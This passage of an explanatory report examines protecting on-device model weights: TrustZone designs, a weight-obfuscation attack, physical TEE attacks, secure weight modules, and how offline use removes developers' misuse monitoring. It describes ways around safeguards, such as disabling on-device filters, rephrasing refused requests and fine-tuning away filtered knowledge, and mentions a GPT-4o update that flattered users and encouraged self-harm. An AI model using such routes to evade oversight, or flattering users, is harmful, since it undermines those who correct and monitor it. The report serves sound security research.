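*TZ-LLM* reduces the first delay by loading weights shortly before the model needs them. This is possible because a conventional language model always uses its layers in the same order. While the accelerator works on one layer, the processor can decrypt the weights for the next, and the phone can read the layer after that from storage.

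After the model finishes an answer, the system releases protected memory gradually, starting with the last layers. If no other app needs the space, the first layers stay in protected memory, so the next answer can start sooner. This order also keeps the remaining protected memory in one continuous block, as TrustZone requires.

#### Sharing the accelerator

The second problem is the driver, the software that controls the accelerator. The tested accelerator's driver has an estimated 60,000 lines of code, including the parts of Linux it depends on. Copying all of this into the secure world would give attackers far more code to search for flaws. Having a full driver in each world would also be slow, because each handover would take 32 milliseconds.

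*TZ-LLM* splits the accelerator's driver in two. The normal world keeps the complicated parts, such as managing power and scheduling jobs. A driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world starts the model's calculations. When the model needs the accelerator, it puts an empty placeholder in the normal world's queue. When the placeholder's turn comes, the secure driver locks the normal world out of the accelerator, waits for any earlier job to finish and only then lets the accelerator read the weights. It also checks that the normal world hasn't repeated or reordered any jobs.

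#### What the protection costs

The tests used four open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on a small computer board with 16 GB of memory. The protected software took 5.2–28.3% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected version and was 1.3–4.9% slower at producing the rest. A 2-second wait for an answer to begin would therefore become 2.1–2.6 seconds, and a speed of 20 tokens per second would fall to 19.0–19.7.

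These figures come from a comparison with an unprotected version that also had to load its weights from storage each time. Compared with a version that always kept its weights in memory, the protected version had an overhead of 2.5–3.7 times for the first token in short chats, but only 8.1–21.2% in tasks with longer prompts. The larger overhead matters most for models too big to keep in memory. A phone with plenty of memory could probably keep Apple's 3-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 0.75 GB, in the secure world all the time.

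Mixture-of-experts models are harder for *TZ-LLM* to handle because it loads every expert, including those the model won't use for the current request. Apple's 20-billion-parameter device model fits in a phone's memory only because most of its experts stay in storage, so *TZ-LLM* would have to choose that model's experts before loading them.

#### A second design for sharing memory

FlexServe, a system by Wu and colleagues, protects memory in small pages that can be anywhere, so it doesn't need continuous blocks. It uses the processor's support for virtual machines to remove each protected page from the normal world's map of memory. Android can't read these pages, but it can request them back when other apps need space. FlexServe wipes any weights from a page before returning it.

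Setting aside 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds, versus 6.44 seconds for a continuous block. On average, FlexServe produced its first token 10.05 times faster than a simple TrustZone design and 2.44 times faster than an improved one that loaded weights in advance and could use the accelerator. It produced later tokens 0.57–6.29% more slowly than an unprotected model. The improved design resembles *TZ-LLM*, but Wu and colleagues did not test the two systems against each other.

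*TZ-LLM* had considered and rejected this kind of memory map. In its tests, the extra step in finding each page slowed other apps by 2.0% on average and by 9.8% at worst. The map also did not stop other components from reading memory directly. FlexServe limits the slowdown by switching the protection off when nobody has used the model for a while, and it blocks direct reads by removing the protected pages from those components' maps too. This takes about 4,500 lines of highly trusted code, and a mistake in them could undo the protection.

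Android also offers protected virtual machines, which could hold a model. According to Wu and colleagues, these need memory for a second operating system and slow the phone even when the model is idle.

Both systems are research prototypes on development boards. The manufacturer's software for the accelerator is closed, so Wu and colleagues had to rely on a volunteer project that had worked out how the accelerator operates. Apple, Google and Samsung would not have this problem with their own chips, so they are in a much better position than an ordinary app developer to build something similar.

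#### The attacks both systems leave out

Neither system is meant to withstand physical or side-channel attacks. *TZ-LLM* explains that TrustZone does not encrypt the phone's memory, so the weights are readable in the memory chips. Someone who could read those chips directly would bypass the secure world. One known method, the cold-boot attack, works because memory chips keep their contents for a short time after losing power.

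Side channels are probably a smaller danger for now. Software in the normal world can observe how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each calculation takes. This may reveal the model's structure, but not the values of its weights. *TZ-LLM* reports that there was no known public case of someone stealing a language model from a device through a side channel.

Running the whole model in a TEE therefore protects well against malicious apps and against owners who only change the software. It protects much less against owners with laboratory equipment, and just one of them could extract the weights and publish them.

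### Disguising the weights

The trusted execution environment (TEE) on most phones can't use the accelerator, so some researchers run the heavy computation outside the TEE. The TEE disguises the weights and sends them to the accelerator, which does the multiplications without access to the real values. The TEE then corrects the result.

A layer's weights form a matrix, or table of numbers, W. The layer computes each number in its output by multiplying the input by one column of W, number by number, and adding the results. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, computing the whole output takes 589,824 multiplications per token.

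The safest disguise would add a different random number to every weight. But to correct the result, the TEE would have to multiply the input by all those random numbers. That takes another 589,824 multiplications, as many as doing the original calculation itself. A practical disguise therefore has to be simple enough to undo with less computation, which also makes it less secure.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined seven published schemes and found that all of them use one or more of the same four operations. They also proved that any practical combination of the four can be written as:

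disguised weights = (W + S + L)DΠ

| Letter | What it stands for | Work for the TEE, per token |
|---|---|---|
| W | The real weights | None, because the accelerator does the multiplications |
| S | Changes to a small share of the weights | About 5,900 multiplications if it changes 1% of them |
| L | Changes to all the weights, built from a few patterns | About 3,100 multiplications for two patterns |
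| D | A scaling factor for each column | 768 divisions |
| Π | A shuffle of the columns | No arithmetic, only moving numbers |

All seven schemes are special cases of this formula, so they share any weakness in its general form.

#### Why a column's direction survives

For example, if a column has only two weights, (3, 4), and the scaling factor is 2, the accelerator receives (6, 8). For the input (1, 2), it calculates 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. The TEE divides this by 2 to get 11, which is correct because 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11.

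The accelerator receives 6 and 8 instead of 3 and 4, but the second number is still four-thirds of the first. If the column is drawn as an arrow on a graph, its length doubles from 5 to 10 and its direction stays the same.

The other operations don't hide the direction well either:

- Shuffling moves the column to another place in the table without changing its numbers.
- Changing a few of a column's 768 weights tilts it only slightly.
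- A column of 768 numbers can vary in 768 independent ways, and changes built from two patterns affect only two of them.

A column's direction is useful to an attacker because many developers start from an open model and train it further. This usually changes the weights only a little, so each column in the private model still points almost the same way as its counterpart in the public one. The attacker can therefore identify the private columns by comparing them with the public ones. The remaining problems are mostly wrong lengths and small errors, which a little extra training can correct.

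Some schemes change the disguise regularly so that an attacker can't study one version for long. Zhou and colleagues found that this can help the attacker, because comparing different disguises of the same weights helps to separate the weights from the disguise.

#### What the attack recovered

Zhou and colleagues tested their attack on five of the published schemes and on the full formula, using four models and a few classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The table gives average accuracy after the attacker trained each model on up to 1% of the task's original training data.

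| What the attacker started from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The real weights | 91.1% |
| Disguised weights, after the attack | 90.0–90.6%, depending on the disguise |
| The public model only | 62.5% |
| Disguised weights, used as they were | 39.6–41.1% |

The last row shows that the disguises stop a careless thief, who would do better to train the public model than to use the stolen file. But the attack recovered nearly all the value of the real weights, even when the disguise combined all four operations.

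The largest model tested had 1.54 billion parameters, about half as many as Apple's smaller device model, and nobody has shown that the attack works equally well on larger ones. The tasks were also narrow, so a copied model that matched the original at sorting film reviews could still be worse at open-ended conversation.

The attacker also needs the public model that the private one came from. For Gemini Nano 4, that would be Gemma 4, which anyone can download. The attack would probably be much harder if a company had trained the model from scratch and never published it. The training data is less of an obstacle, because the device's owner can collect examples by using the model.

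#### A stronger disguise, and its price

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, which mixes columns together so that no single column keeps its direction, and mixes the rows as well. Against this disguise, their attack averaged 62.2% accuracy, about what the attacker could achieve with the public model alone.

This result provides little evidence about how the disguise would fare against an attack designed for it. Zhou and colleagues left that question for future work and don't claim that the disguise is secure in general. Past failures are another reason for caution. A 2025 study broke earlier schemes based on shuffling and scaling, then proposed a stronger one called ArrowCloak, which the 2026 attack broke along with other schemes.

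Disguising weights also takes time. In the prototype, one block of BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018 with 12 such blocks, took about 0.9 seconds to process 768 tokens. The graphics chip needed only 5 milliseconds of this. Nearly all the rest was spent on disguising data, moving it between the two chips and correcting the results. The prototype used Python and a slow connection between the chips, so a commercial version could be much faster. But leaving the multiplications outside the TEE doesn't automatically make a model fast.

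Quantisation is another difficulty. *TZ-LLM* reports that most of these disguises don't work with quantised weights, which phones need to fit a language model. One scheme, TSQP, avoids this problem with special training, but the 2026 attack recovered 90.5% accuracy from it.

A developer that controls the phone's hardware therefore seems better off running the whole model in a TEE, because the accelerator then works inside the protected area and never handles weights that the phone's owner can see.

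### Physical attacks on server TEEs

Servers have more advanced trusted execution environments (TEEs) than most phones do. Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt data before writing it to memory, so someone who reads the memory chips sees only scrambled data. In 2025, researchers showed that a person who can open the machine can get around this protection.

Researchers published three attacks in 2025: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the latest server chips use.

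*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way the chips encrypt memory. As long as the key stays the same, identical data at the same address always produces identical encrypted data. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats, even without being able to read it, and the researchers found ways to recover secrets from these repeats.

#### What TEE.fail achieved

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment for their attack from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. A hobbyist on RAND's scale of attackers could therefore afford the equipment, although the attack still takes considerable skill.

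Researchers recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign false reports that a program was running in a trusted execution environment. They also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects work on AI accelerators, while running the work unprotected. They did this by presenting another computer's attestation as their own.

A developer that relied on these reports would send its weights straight to the attacker. With one stolen signing key, the attacker could get the developer's server to release the model key, instead of having to read a terabyte of weights through a probe on a memory module.

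There was no evidence in October 2025 that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, according to The Hacker News (2025).

#### How the chip makers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because it also considers them out of scope.

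This position is reasonable for a data centre. The companies designed these TEEs to protect customers from a cloud company's software and administrators, and they expect guards and locks to keep people away from the hardware. But the position doesn't address the main threat to weights on a user's device, which is an owner who can open the machine in private.

A software update can't fix the underlying problem. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel has ruled out changing how its current chips encrypt memory. An older Intel TEE for ordinary PCs resisted this kind of attack because it encrypted the same data differently on each write, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, less than Apple's smaller device model needs. Intel moved to the weaker method when it raised the limit to 1 TB for servers. *TEE Anchor* adds that Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly because it was slow,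 and that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic as of 2026.

Attackers don't always need physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that used only software to recover a root secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. A developer that accepts attestations from many generations of hardware is therefore exposed to attacks on the least secure of them.

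These results don't transfer directly to phones. Phone makers solder memory in place, which leaves no slot for an interposer, so an attacker would need a different method. But TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so an attacker who managed to connect to the memory wouldn't have to break any encryption.

The main defence Chuang and colleagues describe is checking where a machine is. A developer could accept only processors it knows to be in secure data centres, as some cryptocurrency projects already do. This is sensible for weights on rented servers, but a user's phone would always fail the check.

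### Closed weights on a customer's servers

A business customer's server room falls between a guarded site and a phone, because the developer doesn't own the machines but knows who does. Gekker and colleagues expect confidential computing to let developers run closed models on customers' servers, and on equipment that internet providers keep near their users, without giving up control of the weights.

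The main benefit of confidential computing is that fewer people could leak the weights. The employee behind the Miqu leak, for example, would have had no readable file to post. In the earlier example, 1,000 people could read the file and the yearly risk of a leak was 9.5%. If confidential computing left only 100 of them with both the physical access and the skill to extract the weights, the risk would fall to 1%.

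People who can open the machine remain a threat, and TEE.fail shows that they need little money to attack it. Contracts, cameras and server inventories can discourage a customer's technician from opening a server, but they would have little effect on an anonymous phone owner.

The technology also needs to cover more than the main processor. Gekker and colleagues want it to protect the weights in the accelerator's memory, the connections between machines and any further training. They note that there is no common standard for checking TEEs from different manufacturers, and that the gap between demonstrations and working systems is substantial. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all supported confidential computing in some form, so developers at least have an interest in closing that gap.

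Confidential computing would better protect Google's weights in its reported arrangement with Apple, but sealing the copy of Gemini would also prevent Apple from freely modifying the model or using its internal computations to train smaller ones.

### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues write that today's TEEs were not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. Even the best TEE relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights. Their paper proposes a device called the secure weight module, which would store a model's weights and do all its calculations inside a single tamper-resistant case.

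Banks already store secret keys in hardware security modules, which use a key on request without revealing it. A secure weight module would do the same with model weights, but it would need the computing power of a full AI accelerator, whereas a bank's module contains a fairly simple chip.

#### How the module would work

The module would have no operating system, and its hardware would carry out only the operations needed for inference. One area of memory would hold the weights, and another would hold the inputs and outputs. The fixed connections between the two would prevent weights from passing into the second area. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations.

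The module would detect attempts to open its case and respond by erasing the secrets inside. The design would also have to keep the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions from revealing the weights. Before sending a model, the developer would use remote attestation to check that the module was genuine and correctly set up.

Because the device would do so little, its designers might be able to prove mathematically that its most important protections work. Such a proof is probably impossible for an ordinary accelerator, which has billions of transistors and a lot of software around it.

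#### When it might arrive

Nobody has built such a module. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that developing hardware that can resist state attackers would take 18 months to 4 years. They say the complete module is probably "several years away from production readiness". If work had started in July 2026, when they published their agenda, the hardware would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030, and the complete module might take longer.

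Several practical questions are also open. Someone has to create and hold the keys that control each module, and could become a target. The developer needs a way to update the module's internal software without giving attackers a way in. Engineers need to diagnose faults in a device designed to reveal almost nothing about itself. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%.

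#### Whether it would work on machines the developer doesn't own

If the module worked as intended, a developer could place closed weights in a customer's building without having to trust the customer nearly as much. Government agencies and companies that can't send their data elsewhere would be obvious users. Gekker and colleagues also suggest that countries could use modules to check whether they are each keeping their commitments about where certain models run.

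The module is much less promising for phones. Gekker and colleagues intend it for the most sensitive deployments and accept that it may not fit into all existing systems. A phone maker would have to fit a sealed accelerator, its memory and its tamper sensors into a thin, battery-powered device and sell millions of them at a price people would pay. Simpler versions of some of these ideas, such as encrypted memory and a dedicated area for weights, seem more realistic.

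The number of copies would also help attackers. A customer with ten modules would have to explain why one was missing, but someone attacking phones could keep buying more. Tamper resistance that occasionally fails might therefore be acceptable in a locked server room but not on a phone.

The module would not prevent distillation either, although small random changes to the model's outputs might make it harder. Gekker and colleagues regard distillation as an unsolved problem for many uses of AI, and think developers need to solve it before the module can fulfil its purpose.

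## What developers cannot see or stop when a model runs offline

Encryption and hardware protection can stop a phone's owner from copying a model's weights, but they don't limit what the owner asks the model to do. A developer can check every request to a model that runs on its own servers, but doesn't know that a request has been made when the model runs offline on a phone.

### One request, online and offline

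Suppose someone asks a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's servers, for a program that steals saved passwords. The request may go through seven steps:

1. Account: The user signs in, which gives the developer an email address and perhaps payment details or proof of identity.
2. Input check: A filter examines the request and can block it.
3. Inference: The model writes an answer, or refuses because of its training.
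4. Output check: Another filter examines the answer before the user sees it.
5. Log: The service stores the request and the answer under the user's account.
6. Investigation: If something looks suspicious, staff read the account's history and look for related accounts.
7. Ban: The developer closes the accounts and may share what it found with the police or other companies.

The table follows the same request on a phone with no connection.

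| Step | What is left offline | What a determined owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Account | At most, a sign-in from when the phone downloaded the model | Buy a used phone that already has the model |
| Input check | A filter on the phone | Switch it off, unless it runs inside a TEE |
| Inference | The model, including its trained refusals | Rephrase the request until the model answers |
| Output check | A filter on the phone | Switch it off, unless it runs inside a TEE |
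| Log | A record on the phone that nobody else reads | Delete it, or never reconnect |
| Investigation | Nothing | Nothing to evade |
| Ban | Nothing until the phone reconnects | Stay offline and keep the current version |

A filter inside the same TEE as the model would be about as hard to remove as the weights are to extract, whereas a filter in ordinary software is protected only by the operating system's restrictions on the owner.

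A model's refusals are also less effective when the developer has no log of requests. On a hosted service, someone who rephrases a refused request fifty times leaves fifty log entries that an investigator can find. Offline, that person can keep trying for as long as they like without the developer seeing the attempts.

### What hosted monitoring has caught

Developers have used these steps to find many organised misusers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to develop password-stealing programs and software for controlling other people's computers. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups.

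In a case from February 2026, ChatGPT refused a user's request, and a log of the user's activity helped to expose a wider operation. The user, a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, had asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that investigators then searched public sources and found online activity that matched some of the tactics the user had described.

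Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The seven areas were cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. In *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, Constantin (2026) notes links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic says it used each case to improve its safeguards, and shared information with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. A developer whose model runs offline also loses this chance to learn from misuse.

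These reports show that hosted monitoring catches real misuse, but they don't show what share of it. The companies chose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that its examples are the most notable, not typical. Catching an operation also doesn't always prevent much harm. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two networks of accounts that the company had banned. Most of the posts OpenAI found from one network had attracted little or no attention, and it found no evidence that the other had reached many people.

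### What hosted monitoring misses

A developer sees only what people do with its own models, so when someone misuses several companies' models, each company has only part of the evidence. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that more and more of the people it caught misusing its models seemed to be using other companies' models too. One influence operation, probably from Russia, had resumed after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators.

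Many of the requests also look harmless. One of the networks from June 2026 asked ChatGPT to do routine office tasks, such as pulling usernames out of text, removing links and arranging data for spreadsheets. Both networks hid their location with VPNs, services that route a connection through another country, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. Criminals can also use stolen accounts registered to their victims, as in the LLMjacking linked to the Fireworks breach.

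The largest gap in what developers can see or stop is the use of models that users run themselves. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. OpenAI could not say why the two networks had used an American service instead.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the attackers combine freely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models, so some of the attacks use services that developers can monitor. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used each route. When an attacker runs an open model on their own machine, no developer can see the attack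 or stop it.

People other than the developer may still notice misuse. The NCSC said that the frameworks exploit no new kinds of weakness and make a lot of "noise" on the victim's network, so they are easy to detect, though future versions might be stealthier. Without help from OpenAI, the social network X appears to have suspended some of the accounts that OpenAI was investigating. Attacking a network or posting in public leaves traces outside the model, but someone who privately asks for help with a weapon may leave none until much later. The developer's inability to see how the model is used therefore matters most in that case.

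### Four separate losses

A developer that lets its model run offline may lose the ability to see or stop misuse, correct the model's faults, and withdraw the model. How much control it loses depends on whether the device ever reconnects and whether someone has extracted the weights.

| Ability | Protected copy that sometimes connects | Protected copy that stays offline | Extracted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
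| Seeing misuse | Only what the device reports | None | None |
| Stopping misuse | Filters on the device, and remote deactivation | Filters on the device | Only what training put into the weights |
| Correcting the model | With the next update | None | None |
| Withdrawing the model | By deleting it or refusing to renew its key | Only if its key expires | None |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because it couldn't recall those copies.

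Developers can correct models on consumer devices more easily than open-weight models. Most people harmed by a model that flatters its users are not trying to avoid updates, so their phones would install the fix the next time they connected. People misusing a model have a reason to stay offline, though, so their copies are much harder to update.

### The argument for monitoring every copy

If one unmonitored copy is enough to break a rule about AI, then anyone who wants to enforce the rule has to know where all the copies are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make this argument about agreements between countries. They assume that a government with a lot of money and expertise may try to cheat. The argument has four steps:

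1. To verify a limit on how people use a model, inspectors must know about every running copy.
2. They must also confirm that each copy runs with the agreed oversight.
3. The most promising way to achieve both is to keep the weights at a few closely monitored sites.
4. Security at those sites must therefore be strong enough to stop the weights from leaving, even if insiders help.

#### Whether inspectors need to know every copy

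The first step holds for some rules and not others. A ban on using a model to design weapons fails if someone uses even one hidden copy to design one. A rule that chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine could still work, because inspectors could test a sample of services and a few violations would do limited damage.

Partial monitoring can catch people who break a strict rule, but it catches fewer than its coverage suggests. Suppose developers monitor 90% of use. If misusers chose their copies at random, monitoring would cover 90% of misuse. That would fall to 45% if half of them switched to unmonitored copies and the rest still chose at random. The careful misusers, who may also be the most dangerous, would escape.

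The threat reports suggest that many people don't switch. The two networks from June 2026 used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, although they could have run Chinese open models at home. Partial monitoring therefore seems worthwhile against ordinary crime and clumsy propaganda. It is much less useful against a government that deliberately breaks a treaty, the case Scher and Thiergart consider. But they warn against rejecting imperfect methods even then, since several weak ones together may make cheating difficult.

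#### Whether oversight of known copies would work

Knowing where a copy runs doesn't show what its operator is doing with it. Scher and Thiergart suggest placing filters at each site, but say it may be hard to verify that the filters work if the operator wants to cheat. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. If they repeated a random 1% of requests, they would probably miss a single concealed violation, but would have a 95% chance of sampling at least one if there were 300. This assumes that the operator has to submit a complete record of its requests, which again depends on the weights staying where inspectors can watch them.

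#### Whether the weights have to stay in a few places

Scher and Thiergart consider other ways to track models. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them, but the chips might not be secure enough. Attacks on server trusted execution environments (TEEs) in 2025 support that doubt. Governments could instead require controls on nearly all AI chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that these controls would take two to six years to develop, compared with one to five years for keeping weights inside a few data centres.

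Consumer devices are the hardest to control. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably infeasible to bring all consumer hardware under such controls. They add that controls on data centres could still be effective if a model runs much more slowly elsewhere. For example, a project that needs 100 million tokens would take under six hours on a server producing 5,000 tokens per second, but 39 days on a phone producing 30. That delay is a nuisance for someone running a large hacking campaign, but the slower speed makes almost no difference to someone who needs only a few pages of dangerous advice.

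#### Whether the sites could be secure enough

The fourth step goes beyond RAND's security levels, which are mainly meant to protect a developer's weights from outsiders and disloyal staff. A treaty would also have to stop the developer or its host government from secretly copying the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries might cooperate on security at the sites, and say the security itself would probably need continuous monitoring.

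The argument is convincing for a model so dangerous that a single hidden copy would be unacceptable. No protection now available would be enough to allow such a model onto consumer devices. The argument doesn't show that developers have to monitor every small model that summarises text messages, since few people would want a treaty to cover those models.

### Safeguards inside the weights

When a model runs offline, the safeguards in its weights may be the only ones left, and further training can remove them. Researchers have therefore tried to make safeguards that last, mainly by keeping a model from learning dangerous material.

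#### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They measured the effect with questions about related but relatively harmless biology.

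Their filter had up to two stages. First, a program searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and passed more than 90% of documents without further checks. A small language model then classified the rest, so that a harmless document with a few suspicious words could stay. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

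The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about that subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, people could undo earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, within several hundred steps.

However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood further training combined with such information in the prompt.

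#### How long the effect lasts

Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of earlier research, but it costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, and some attackers would lack the skill. In the paper's experiments on models that analyse proteins, filtering virus data out of the training set made the models moderately worse at tasks involving viral proteins. Undoing this cost about $80 at most, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

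Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the *Deep Ignorance* result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that a model that lacks dangerous information may still learn it quickly.

Developers can also filter out unwanted knowledge and train the model against it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the fifth of the training data most related to medicine. Every 50 training steps, they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with one trained on all the data.

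The benefit grew with the size of the model. The new method required about three times as much text as filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much at just over 1 billion. The largest model still caught up after only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of its original training tokens. Nobody has shown whether the trend continues in models as large as those on the best phones.

#### Where filtering fits

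Leaving knowledge of a subject out of a model still limits what the model can do after someone extracts the weights, while a separate filter does not. This safeguard also works offline. But honest users also get a model with less information about the subject, so a nurse or a biology student might find it less useful.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best for whole areas of science and engineering, and less well for general tendencies such as using offensive language. They regard whether it works against hacking as an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering may therefore help least against hacking, which is the misuse the NCSC warned about and the one with the clearest evidence of current harm.

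### Partial remedies

A developer could also try to keep some control over a model copy on a user's device. Some methods burden honest offline users more than others, and most stop working once someone extracts the weights.

#### Keys that expire

The developer could give each device a key that decrypts the model only until a certain date. The device would get a new key whenever it connected. To withdraw the model, or to ban one user, the developer would stop issuing keys.

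With a 30-day key, a banned user could keep using the model for up to 30 days after the last renewal, and an honest user could stay offline for just as long before losing access. Each day cut from that period would make bans take effect up to a day sooner but also allow one less day of offline use. A sailor on a two-month voyage would lose the model halfway through, as would someone whose government shut down the internet for that long. If the developer went out of business or stopped supporting an old phone, the model on that phone would stop working permanently.

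An offline device can't get the time from a server, so it also needs a clock that its owner can't turn back. Even with a perfect clock, someone who extracts the decrypted weights can keep using them, because only the key expires.

#### Regular check-ins

A device could also send the developer a report each time it reconnects. The report might confirm that the model and its filters are unaltered, or count suspicious requests. This would restore some of the developer's ability to see misuse, but only on devices that reconnect and only after the misuse has happened.

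A developer would learn little from counts of flagged requests alone. Suppose that 100 million devices handle 20 requests a day each, and 1 request in a million is serious misuse. Each day there would be 2 billion requests, of which 2,000 would be serious misuse. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others would produce 1,800 correct flags and about 2 million false ones. A hosted service has the same problem, but its staff can read the flagged conversations and the accounts' histories. The developer would have to collect conversations from users' devices to do the same, and users would lose much of the privacy that offline use gives them.

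Requiring check-ins has the same drawback as an expiring key, since the device has to stop working if its owner never connects. If check-ins are optional, people misusing the model will skip them, and a copy extracted from the device doesn't check in either way.

#### Filters on the device

Filters burden an honest offline user the least. They work without a connection and send nothing to the developer, and Google's SafetyCore checks images this way. But filters use storage and battery power, and when they block a reasonable request, the user has nobody to appeal to.

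External filters can stop people who make a bad request on impulse or don't know how to get around them. Casper and colleagues say anyone with access to the model can trivially disable these filters, so the filters won't stop someone who has extracted the model.

#### Sending harder requests to a server

A phone can run a small model for simple tasks and send the rest to a larger model at a guarded site. The developer can check the requests sent to the larger model, and can correct or withdraw that model at any time. This protection holds even if someone extracts the weights on the phone, because the larger model's weights were never stored there.

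Offline users cannot use the larger model. They could still get a translation or a short summary on a plane, but a long programming task might have to wait. The developer also gains no control over misuse that requires only the small model, and small models improve every year.

Scher and Thiergart mention a more speculative version in which one model runs partly on the device and partly on a server. If the server kept even one of the model's layers, nobody could use the model without contacting the server, so the developer would know about every use. However, honest users would also be unable to run the model offline. A determined attacker might still get around the split by recording what the device sends to the missing layer and what it receives back, then training a replacement. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the server's part would have to be very difficult to reproduce.

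### The privacy objection

Everything that helps a developer catch misuse also lets it see the private activity of people who have done nothing wrong. People ask AI models about illnesses, legal trouble, money and their marriages. For many of them, the reason to use an offline model is that the developer can't see what it is doing.

OpenAI's June 2026 account shows how much an investigator can learn. Staff saw draft posts, internal work reports and a plan for software to monitor public opinion. OpenAI suspected that one group was connected to China's security services because of its questions about protests, school bullying and police incidents. The staff were exposing people who harass dissidents, but the same methods could identify a dissident, a journalist's source or a lawyer's client.

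Users also have to trust the company's judgement about what counts as misuse. One network that OpenAI banned spread the message that data centres raise household electricity bills, which conflicts with OpenAI's interests because it depends on data centres. OpenAI says it banned the network because the operators were running a covert campaign and posing as Americans, and it found that some of their material came from a legitimate newspaper. Covert deception is a reasonable ground for a ban, but outsiders can check only the evidence that OpenAI published.

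A log is also a risk. A government may demand it, an employee may misuse it, and thieves may steal it, as they did with the prompts at three hosting companies in 2026. A request that never leaves the phone avoids these dangers, although someone who takes the phone may still find the request on it.

Developers can make monitoring less intrusive by letting software do most of the checking, requiring a second person's approval before anyone reads a conversation, and deleting logs after a short time. Scher and Thiergart describe filters that would let inspectors check whether a site follows the rules while seeing less of what it does. But each limit makes investigations harder. The investigator who found the wider operation in February 2026 needed the user's other requests. If the service had already deleted them, only the refusal would have been left to examine.

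The privacy objection to monitoring is strongest for models that can do little harm, because monitoring them would expose millions of conversations to catch a few spammers. It is weaker if a single unnoticed user could cause a disaster. Even then, ordinary users of hosted models could lose their privacy while the most careful misusers switched to equally capable open models, which this monitoring would not cover. Servers that hide requests from their own operators would answer much of the objection, but they would also hide misuse.

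## What users and society gain from copies on devices

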